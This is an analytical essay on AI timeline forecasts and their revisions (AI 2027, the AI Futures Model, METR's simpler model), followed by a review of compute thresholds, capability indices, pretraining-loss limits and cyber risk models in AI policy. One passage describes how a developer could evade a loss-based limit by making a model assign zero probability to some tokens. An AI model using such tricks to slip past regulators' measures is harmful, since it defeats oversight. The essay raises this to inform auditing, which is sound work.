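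The forecasters adjusted for such events by judgement in a separate, overall forecast. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2033 because governments might intervene, a crisis such as an invasion of Taiwan might occur, and leading companies might have setbacks or might not prioritise building a superhuman coder. These adjustments are hard to audit, since no code or formula connects the reasons to the extra year.

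Most people care about a superhuman coder only as a step towards AI that affects things like their job or their safety. The authors give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. That person needs to know when AI will change legal work. A coding forecast helps them only if they also make assumptions about how quickly better code leads to better AI and how quickly law firms adopt that AI.

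titotal advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid steps that would be disastrous if they turned out to be wrong. The authors agree, but say that such plans must also cope with AI arriving soon, and that "extreme uncertainty" gives no guidance until someone attaches probabilities to it. If it meant an equal chance for each of the next 1,000 years, the law student could ignore AI. If it meant giving some weight to what AI companies' own researchers expect, the student could not. The authors have the better of this exchange, but a rough probability such as "somewhere between 10% and 50% by 2030" would serve the student as well as a simulated distribution.

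### Rule 7: the missing global analysis

Lifland and Jurkovic did a proper uncertainty analysis by randomly varying most inputs at the same time. Saltelli and colleagues found that many published papers do less. However, Lifland and Jurkovic did not calculate which inputs caused the spread in their results.

The May update came closer. Lifland listed seven changes to the model and reported how much each moved the median, using 5,000 simulations for each. For the simpler method, the new treatment of diminishing returns added 13 months, making faster growth more likely at longer horizons added 5, and the other changes had effects of 3 months or less. The seven effects sum to 21 months, but the median moved by 18. Lifland attributes the difference to random error of a month or two in each figure, which could well be the reason. Interactions between the changes could also contribute, and one-at-a-time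 results cannot distinguish them from random error.

He made a better comparison for the two sources of accelerating growth, the shrinking doubling time and AI's effect on research. He ran the model with both, with each one alone and with neither. Those four versions are enough to reveal an interaction, but he only graphed the results and did not calculate the interaction's size.

A full global sensitivity analysis would have been easy because the model is short and runs quickly, and anyone with the code can still do one. The modellers could have treated the choice of curve as another uncertain input and computed total sensitivity indices for every input. They would then have known before publication how much of the spread came from the 10% rule and how much from the target horizon, which ranged from a month to 1,200 years.

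### The case for publishing a flawed model

titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but did object to people basing major decisions on them. In physics, titotal wrote, a model should have a strong theoretical justification or a good record against data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither.

The AI Futures Project answers that people cannot avoid betting on how fast AI will develop. Someone who ignores AI when choosing a career is in effect betting that it will develop slowly. People can base that bet on models with little data, numerical guesses, general impressions, or no thought at all, and the group holds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares its work to military war games about Taiwan, which do not predict a war accurately but leave the players better prepared.

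The group gives three further reasons for publishing. Readers can see why the authors hold their views, other researchers can criticise the model or build on it, and people can check its year-by-year predictions of time horizons before the final date. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* states the second reason more bluntly, saying that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet and then listen.

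The interpolation bug is good evidence for this argument. If Lifland had only said "probably around 2027", nobody could have found a nine-month error in his reasoning, because there would have been no steps to inspect. Publishing the model let a stranger find the error, and the authors corrected it.

But an intuition presented as an intuition would also have carried less authority. According to the reply, the story went viral and the timelines model did not, so most readers saw the date without the calculations behind it, and many will not have seen the corrections. Reinhart and Rogoff's debt threshold also kept circulating after it was corrected. Open publication mainly benefits people who read the supplement, rather than those who see only a graph and are at risk of false confidence.

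The authors could have kept most of the benefits and reduced that risk by releasing the model to critics a few months before the story, or by printing the range of dates on the graph itself. They have since revised their dates. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model that replaced this one puts full automation of coding about three to five years later.

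## How AI timeline models were revised and how forecasts fared, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project attributes that delay more to improvements in its modelling than to new evidence about AI. With every input at its median, the April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it that December, predicts one in December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before then. It attributes about one year each to revised inputs, slower growth in companies' computing power and staff, and a limit on the computing power available for experiments.

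### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model's main milestone is an automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which must also be very fast and cheap.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a company get the same result from a tenth of the operations, its effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. Each run has four steps:

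1. Extend METR's trend to the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute required.
2. Simulate how soon the leading company gets there, given its chips, its staff and the help its AI gives to its coders.
3. Simulate how quickly AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
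4. Simulate whether AI that has replaced the researchers improves faster and faster, or stalls until the company gets more chips.

With Lifland's inputs, better research taste could sustain runaway growth without more chips or better coding in 38% of the model's simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before.

Readers can adjust the inputs on a website and see how the forecast dates change. The project tells them that only some of the values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

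### The shape of the curve

The new model replaces the April 2025 model's three fixed curves with an adjustable input for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. It measures doublings against effective compute instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips slows the growth in time horizons. The default is still superexponential growth because, as the group argued in its reply to titotal, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its time horizon.

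This setting has a very large effect on the forecast date. When Kokotajlo switched his own version to exponential growth, the forecast arrival of an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the recent doubling time of about four months would last, the forecast was 2030. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this setting alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

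Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo leaned against treating this as evidence for the steeper curve. Scores on other benchmarks also rose faster, although the argument for superexponential growth doesn't apply to them. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they cannot keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

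### Published dates and ranges

In December 2025 Lifland gave an 80% interval of mid-2027 to 2085 for the arrival of an automated coder, with a median of mid-2032. The model's median with his inputs was late 2030. He added more than a year, mainly to account for mistakes he had not yet found and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range in both directions.

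The press often compared the wrong numbers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles that compared the most likely year given in 2025 with a date from the new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. Several also attributed the date shown on the website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's inputs. The group had noted this in a corner of the page, and has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

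The same post traces both forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half the group announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
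| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By late 2020, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2030, from roughly 2070 in 2018. Swings this large indicate how uncertain the subject is and are a reason to treat any single date in the table as a rough estimate.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time after METR tested newer AI systems. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and he could as easily have made it a year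 earlier or later.

When a reader asked what explained the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, the AI Futures Project first named their doubling times, 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's date was about 27 months away, and a doubling time one-eighth longer would delay it by only about three months, so other inputs must account for most of the gap.

One reader of the forecasts has reported that the 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence are more than 100 years apart for both Kokotajlo and Lifland. This is hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025, when he put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6%. For his 90th percentile to fall after 2125, he would also have to give at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives before 2050 but superintelligence takes more than 75 years after that, yet his median for the time between the two was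 about a year. The claim is possible for Lifland, whose range for an automated coder alone covers 57 years, but it is unconfirmed. The reported gap may come from the model's raw output, in which some intelligence explosions stall, before either man adjusted it.

### Faults repaired and faults that remain

| Fault found in 2025 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| The code gave AI too much credit for speeding up research | Repaired |
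| The original model ignored diminishing returns to research | Repaired |
| The RE-Bench stage served little purpose | Dropped |
| The 10% shrinkage was fixed and weakly supported | Adjustable, but still a judgement |
| Nobody knew what time horizon would be enough | Unresolved, though the model now has two alternatives to time horizon |
| The model had no input for a missing breakthrough | Unresolved |

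In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at a constant four months per doubling. He also noted that under METR's method, an AI system that gets strictly better at some group of tasks can end up with a shorter measured time horizon.

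In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project found further problems with its model. The model treated current progress as if people were making it without AI's help, which made the forecasts too early. It also left out the time a company needs to train a new AI system each time it improves its algorithms, so takeoff looked too fast.

The last problem was one of framing, which an auditor applying rule 6 would have asked about at the start. The forecasters had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their documents implied that they had allowed for government action, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. For over a year, readers who compared different forecasters' dates may therefore have been comparing answers to different questions. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

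### Replacing time horizon with coding speed

The group's preferred alternative to time horizon is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate until the uplift reaches the target for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

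The target matters much less here than it does with time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months. The starting value is uncertain and matters more. Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study that measured a gain of 4% to 20%. METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4. Lowering the starting uplift from 4 to 1.04, with everything else unchanged, moves the arrival of an automated coder from 13 months away to 44.

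The doubling time is also based partly on staff surveys, which put the uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the increase could come from the change in method. METR also found in an earlier study that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The surveys imply a doubling time of about 2 months, or about 3.5 months when corrected for the later AI system being ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the uplift was doubling more slowly.

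One commenter raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up does not show that AI can work without the people it speeds up, so evidence of AI working alone should count for more. The full model partly addresses this by estimating which coding tasks AI can do, but that estimate also starts from uplift.

The other alternative relates AI companies' revenue to their systems' capabilities. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the group found "somewhat encouraging". This agreement should carry little weight, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the simple version's results before he set his uplift figures.

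The dates became only slightly earlier. Brendan, a third forecaster who joined for this update, used the model and got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### The search for a global sensitivity analysis

Rule 7 was written for models like the AI Futures Model, which has 33 inputs. The project has published what one of its developers calls a basic sensitivity analysis, and the main sliders on its website control the inputs that matter most. But nobody appears to have published total sensitivity indices for the model, so readers cannot tell how much of the spread in its forecast dates comes from interactions between inputs.

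METR's simpler model, which one researcher built in about 15 hours, comes closer. It has eight parameters and forecasts the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$f = \sigma\big(v(\log(CS) - \log E)\big)$$

Here $C$ is compute, $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and $v$ sets how steeply automation rises. People do whatever AI can't, so their work goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%.

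METR let $1/v$ range from 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at 1.5 and about 240 million times as much at 4.2. At METR's starting rates, with algorithms becoming 5 times as efficient and compute growing 2.6-fold each year, this would take 2.7 years at 1.5 and 7.5 years at 4.2. The full model changes both figures because AI speeds up research and compute growth later slows.

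METR's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. To see what drives this date, the researcher plotted the median against each parameter while all the others varied at random. This is much better than holding the others at their standard values, and it resembles a first-order sensitivity index. Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research delayed the date most.

The plot can't show interactions, though, and METR misreads it slightly on that point. METR concludes that the date would pass 2036 only if automation were slow and returns also diminished steeply. By METR's own figures, $1/v$ above 3.6 is enough on its own, and the range for $1/v$ goes up to 4.2. A total sensitivity index for each of the two parameters would have settled the matter.

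METR also concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. However, the simulations always assume that compute keeps growing, so they don't estimate how likely progress is to stall. METR puts little weight on the exact dates and calls the parameter ranges "basically educated guesses".

Older models have the same gap. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model divided AI research into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Epoch AI, a research group, took a similar approach in GATE, an economic model of AI automation. Epoch says GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its broad patterns, and warns that its solutions become unreliable for some input values. A global sensitivity analysis has to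 run the model across the whole range of inputs, so the analyst would need to remove the unreliable runs before working out what caused the rest of the spread in results.

### How the authors of AI 2027 scored themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's own predictions for 2025, from its AI 2027 story, with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted, and puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

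Individual results varied widely around the average. The authors had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve that the authors had shared in 2025.

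The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published the results of both methods and explained their choice, as rule 5 would require.

They also judged the story's qualitative claims, mostly favourably. Some were easy to get right, and the authors admit that one long passage was already true when they published it. Others were too vague to be proved wrong. One reader pointed out that "frequently" updated AI models could mean anything from daily to yearly updates. The story put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead was 2 months at most.

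By mid-2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may be because the authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. A forecaster's record should keep old predictions, even though they are less informative about the current pace. The authors also acknowledged a new miss. The story had China bringing its AI companies together in a national effort by then, and they saw no sign of it.

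Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast. The story put full automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, it would take 28 months, which gives mid-2027. This assumes that the pace will hold, even though the story's later events are much more ambitious than its early ones.

### How other forecasts fared

Earlier AI forecasts both overestimated and underestimated progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project also quotes Lifland admitting in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By then he had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

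Experts' answers also depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound similar.

One-year forecasts had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents expected AI to score about 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88% against an actual 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

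Forecasts about AI are also not independent tests, because benchmark scores and revenue tend to rise together when progress speeds up. Everyone who expected a slow year then gets both wrong. A company leader who predicts rapid progress every year will seem accurate in a fast one. Such leaders also have products to sell, which is the first thing an auditor would ask about under rule 1, and an accurate forecast does not remove that conflict of interest.

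### Caution and slowness

An unknown mistake in a timeline model can make its dates too early or too late, so it usually justifies a wider range on both sides. Kokotajlo ended up giving such a range, although he also wrote that erring on the side of caution meant pushing his dates later. Many people likewise treat a late date for advanced AI as the careful one. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes and has some evidence for doing so, since the largest error in the old model had made its dates too early.

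METR calls three of its assumptions "deliberately conservative" because they delay automation, though it notes that another of its simplifications makes it come sooner. The three are conservative if the claim is that AI will transform research by the mid-2030s at the latest, since relaxing them would bring the date forward. For someone preparing for the risks, the same assumptions are incautious, because a cautious plan would allow for early automation, just as an engineer designing a flood wall assumes a high flood.

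Rule 3 applies to uncertainty ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow. A minister who hears that AI could transform the economy in two years or in eighty may decide to wait, and a company that opposes regulation has an incentive to emphasize the later date. But the width of Lifland's interval, nearly 60 years, does not by itself violate the rule, because he explained its source and gave a median.

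### When a bad model gets the right answer

With its coding error, the old timelines model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. After the repairs, it gave about 30%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a company builds a superhuman coder in 2027, the faulty version will score 0.20 and the repaired one 0.49. The faulty version's better score would not be a reason to restore the error.

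If no one builds a superhuman coder by then, the scores are 0.30 and 0.09, and the repaired version does better. That would not show that the model is sound, because its curve would be as weakly supported as before. A sound model could also give a 2027 arrival a 30% chance and see it happen, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Separating skill from luck takes many forecasts. Weather forecasters have millions, while AI 2027's self-assessment covered 15, almost half of them about computing power.

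A forecast's early success is an especially poor guide to the shape of a curve. Suppose a time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and the doubling time then either stays constant or shrinks by 10% with each doubling. After a year the two curves differ by only about 20%, too little for METR's measurements to distinguish them with any confidence. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150. A good fit in the first year therefore supports both curves, and a forecaster who chose the wrong one would have no warning of the error.

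Better data would help most in the second and third years, when the curves separate, but Kokotajlo feared that it wouldn't exist. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more, and he worried that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027.

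## Capability measures, compute thresholds and risk estimates in AI policy

If METR stops measuring time horizons, governments will rely more on numbers that AI companies produce about themselves and on measures simple enough to write into law. The simplest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model.

### Thresholds in European and American law

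The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

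California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses $10^{26}$.

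Training a typical language model takes roughly six times as many operations as the number of parameters (here, the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Companies rarely publish either number. For this example, an outsider who guessed twice the true value for both would get four times the true total, almost enough to reach California's threshold.

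### Whether capability follows compute

A compute threshold rests on the structural assumption that models trained with more operations are more capable, and so more dangerous. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can also increase capability by using more efficient algorithms. In the METR timelines model in the previous section, algorithms initially become five times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could use $10^{25}$ operations to match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations about 17 months earlier.

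The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers the training that California counts.

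Most of 2026's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but the company must publish a report on release only for models above the threshold. Kaplan gave no totals for individual models, so it is unclear from his statement whether any were also below Europe's threshold of $10^{25}$.

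Outsiders have to take the statement largely on trust. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had earlier guessed that several of Anthropic's Opus models used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. After the announcement, he worked through what a total four times smaller would imply about their size and running costs. He also noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than $10^{26}$.

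Extra compute can also improve a model less than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked rivals' algorithmic improvements.

### The case for a cheap first filter

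Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. Suppose a chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching $10^{26}$ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so no university laboratory or small firm will reach that total by accident. A developer can also calculate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and electricity.

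A filter will miss some dangerous models, and a legislature has to decide how many misses to accept. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a full assessment costs $1 million. If a high threshold selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, the assessments cost $30 million and two dangerous models go unassessed. If a lower threshold selects 100 models, including all ten dangerous ones, the assessments cost $100 million. The better choice depends on how much harm the two missed models could do, and nobody can work that out from the number of operations.

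Both laws partly allow for this. The Commission can change its threshold and designate individual models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

Legislators could also apply a threshold to a company's total compute instead of to each model. Transformer reports that AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company-wide threshold would cover a developer that uses a lot of compute on research and then trains a strong model with little, but it would not cover a smaller rival that copies the method.

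Proposals for international agreements depend more on compute, because inspectors would look for secret projects by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN feared that smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models, if they couldn't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. For example, if training Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need $10^{26}$. Both inputs are his guesses, so inspectors could not safely base a monitoring threshold on them.

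### DeepMind's index of its own progress

A regulator could avoid relying on compute by measuring what AI systems can do. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article from the same month, reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

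The following month, however, DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part five times as fast. The project then takes 76% as long as before, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. A manager could reasonably call this a major factor in faster releases, and a safety team insignificant. A reader can't choose between the descriptions without knowing how large a speed-up counts as "significant".

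Research could also be speeding up while the index rises at a constant rate. If each extra point takes 10% more research than the last, the research needed per point grows 2.6-fold over ten points, so a lab whose index rose steadily would be doing research 2.6 times as fast by the end. More staff and chips could account for all of that increase, or AI could account for some of it. The index would rise at the same rate in either case, so DeepMind's explanation for Argon's score is an assumption to examine separately from the score.

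Sensitivity auditing's rules on rhetoric and transparency matter here because DeepMind defines the index, and outsiders cannot recompute an internal index without its help. DeepMind's incentives conflict. A finding of no speed-up helps a company argue that its safety precautions are still adequate, while talk of self-improvement may impress customers and investors. These incentives don't show that either statement is false or made in bad faith, but they are a good reason to have someone else calculate the index.

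Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is easier to check, because it describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work. Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, to earlier results on four measures of capability, and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for those three used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch warned that the three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can most easily train AI by checking its answers automatically.

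The change Epoch found doesn't contradict DeepMind, because it dates from 2024 and AI models can improve faster without AI doing the research. An auditor should also ask Epoch about ownership, because OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, one of the problem sets in Epoch's mathematics index.

Anthropic's figures suggest more acceleration than DeepMind's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up AI development, and gives the example that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is easy to count but is a weak measure of research progress, because engineers with a fast coding tool may write programs they would previously have skipped.

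Anthropic also has its own capability index. A comment under *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the company's Mythos model, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 lay about one point, or less than a month's progress, above a trend of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic had fitted that trend to eight models, excluding Mythos. The commenter concluded that Mythos had probably not sped up the work on Opus, but also considered that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's outputs, which could have kept Opus from falling below the trend.

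### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss on a set of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

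where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. Better predictions give a lower loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$, or 2 in this example.

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on it would address the main gap in compute thresholds. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. A limit on loss would give companies a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

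In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could cheat such a limit. A model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. It would appear to be far from the limit even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd way of dividing text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would therefore want skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any hidden ability.

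They also worry that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, and could then make a sudden jump when the limit ends. They still support the proposal because a delay gives people time to prepare, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic research too.

### What a legal limit on growth would need

Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. The Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

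Officials could not enforce such a limit without an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3 as measured by pretraining loss, but it gained 22 points on Lorica's capability scores. A company that had to slow down would prefer the measure that showed less progress, and its critics would prefer the other.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Even with an agreed index, if going from 150 to 160 adds far more dangerous abilities than going from 130 to 140, a limit of ten points a year gets looser as AI improves. The regulator could instead define steps by what they allow someone to do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Those steps would be easier to connect to harm, but evaluators would need new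 tests for each one.

Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and Lorica notes that many benchmarks have already become obsolete. Congress would do better to specify who chooses the measure, who runs it and how often they review it than to write one test into the law. The evaluators inside companies could then repeat the measurement, which outsiders can't do for DeepMind's index.

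### From attack steps to simulated losses

Compute and capability scores do not measure harm, so some researchers try to estimate it directly with quantitative risk models. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of AI-enabled cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model divides a type of attack into steps, using a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. Experts estimate from AI systems' scores on hacking tests how AI at that level would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns these estimates into a range of losses.

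The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, and a successful attack costs its victim $2 million. Every attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the previous one has worked. The chance of completing all five is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and the expected loss is about $156 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17% and the expected loss more than doubles, to about $336 million a year.

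Mistakes in the estimates multiply in the same way. Suppose the chance of success at each step with AI's help is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. If the experts' errors at the five steps are independent, the overall chance averages 17%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the experts err in the same direction at every step, the average is 20% and the standard deviation 12 points. A modeller who wrongly assumed independent errors would report far too narrow a range.

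Experts' errors are probably related, since they read the same reports and discuss the same incidents. SaferAI used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings, but it can also draw everyone towards the same mistake. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. The models can produce many more estimates than people can, but they were trained on much of the same published material, so their agreement with the human experts is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

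SaferAI's report acknowledges significant uncertainty and argues that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The AI 2027 forecasters gave a similar reason for publishing their model. This is a good reason to publish the chain of estimates, but a minister who receives only the final loss figure can't use it to locate a disagreement. The manifesto's principle on framing raises the question of whether defenders in these models also get better AI. If they do, attackers' chance of success at some steps could fall.

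### Evidence that companies keep secret

Under the transparency rule, outsiders should be able to repeat the work, but publishing everything about AI can cause harm. Criminals could learn where to use AI from a cyber risk model that ranks the steps at which it helps most. If a company publishes the text it uses to measure loss, developers may train on it and get artificially good scores. A detailed account of an efficient training method would also reveal trade secrets and help competitors build stronger models sooner.

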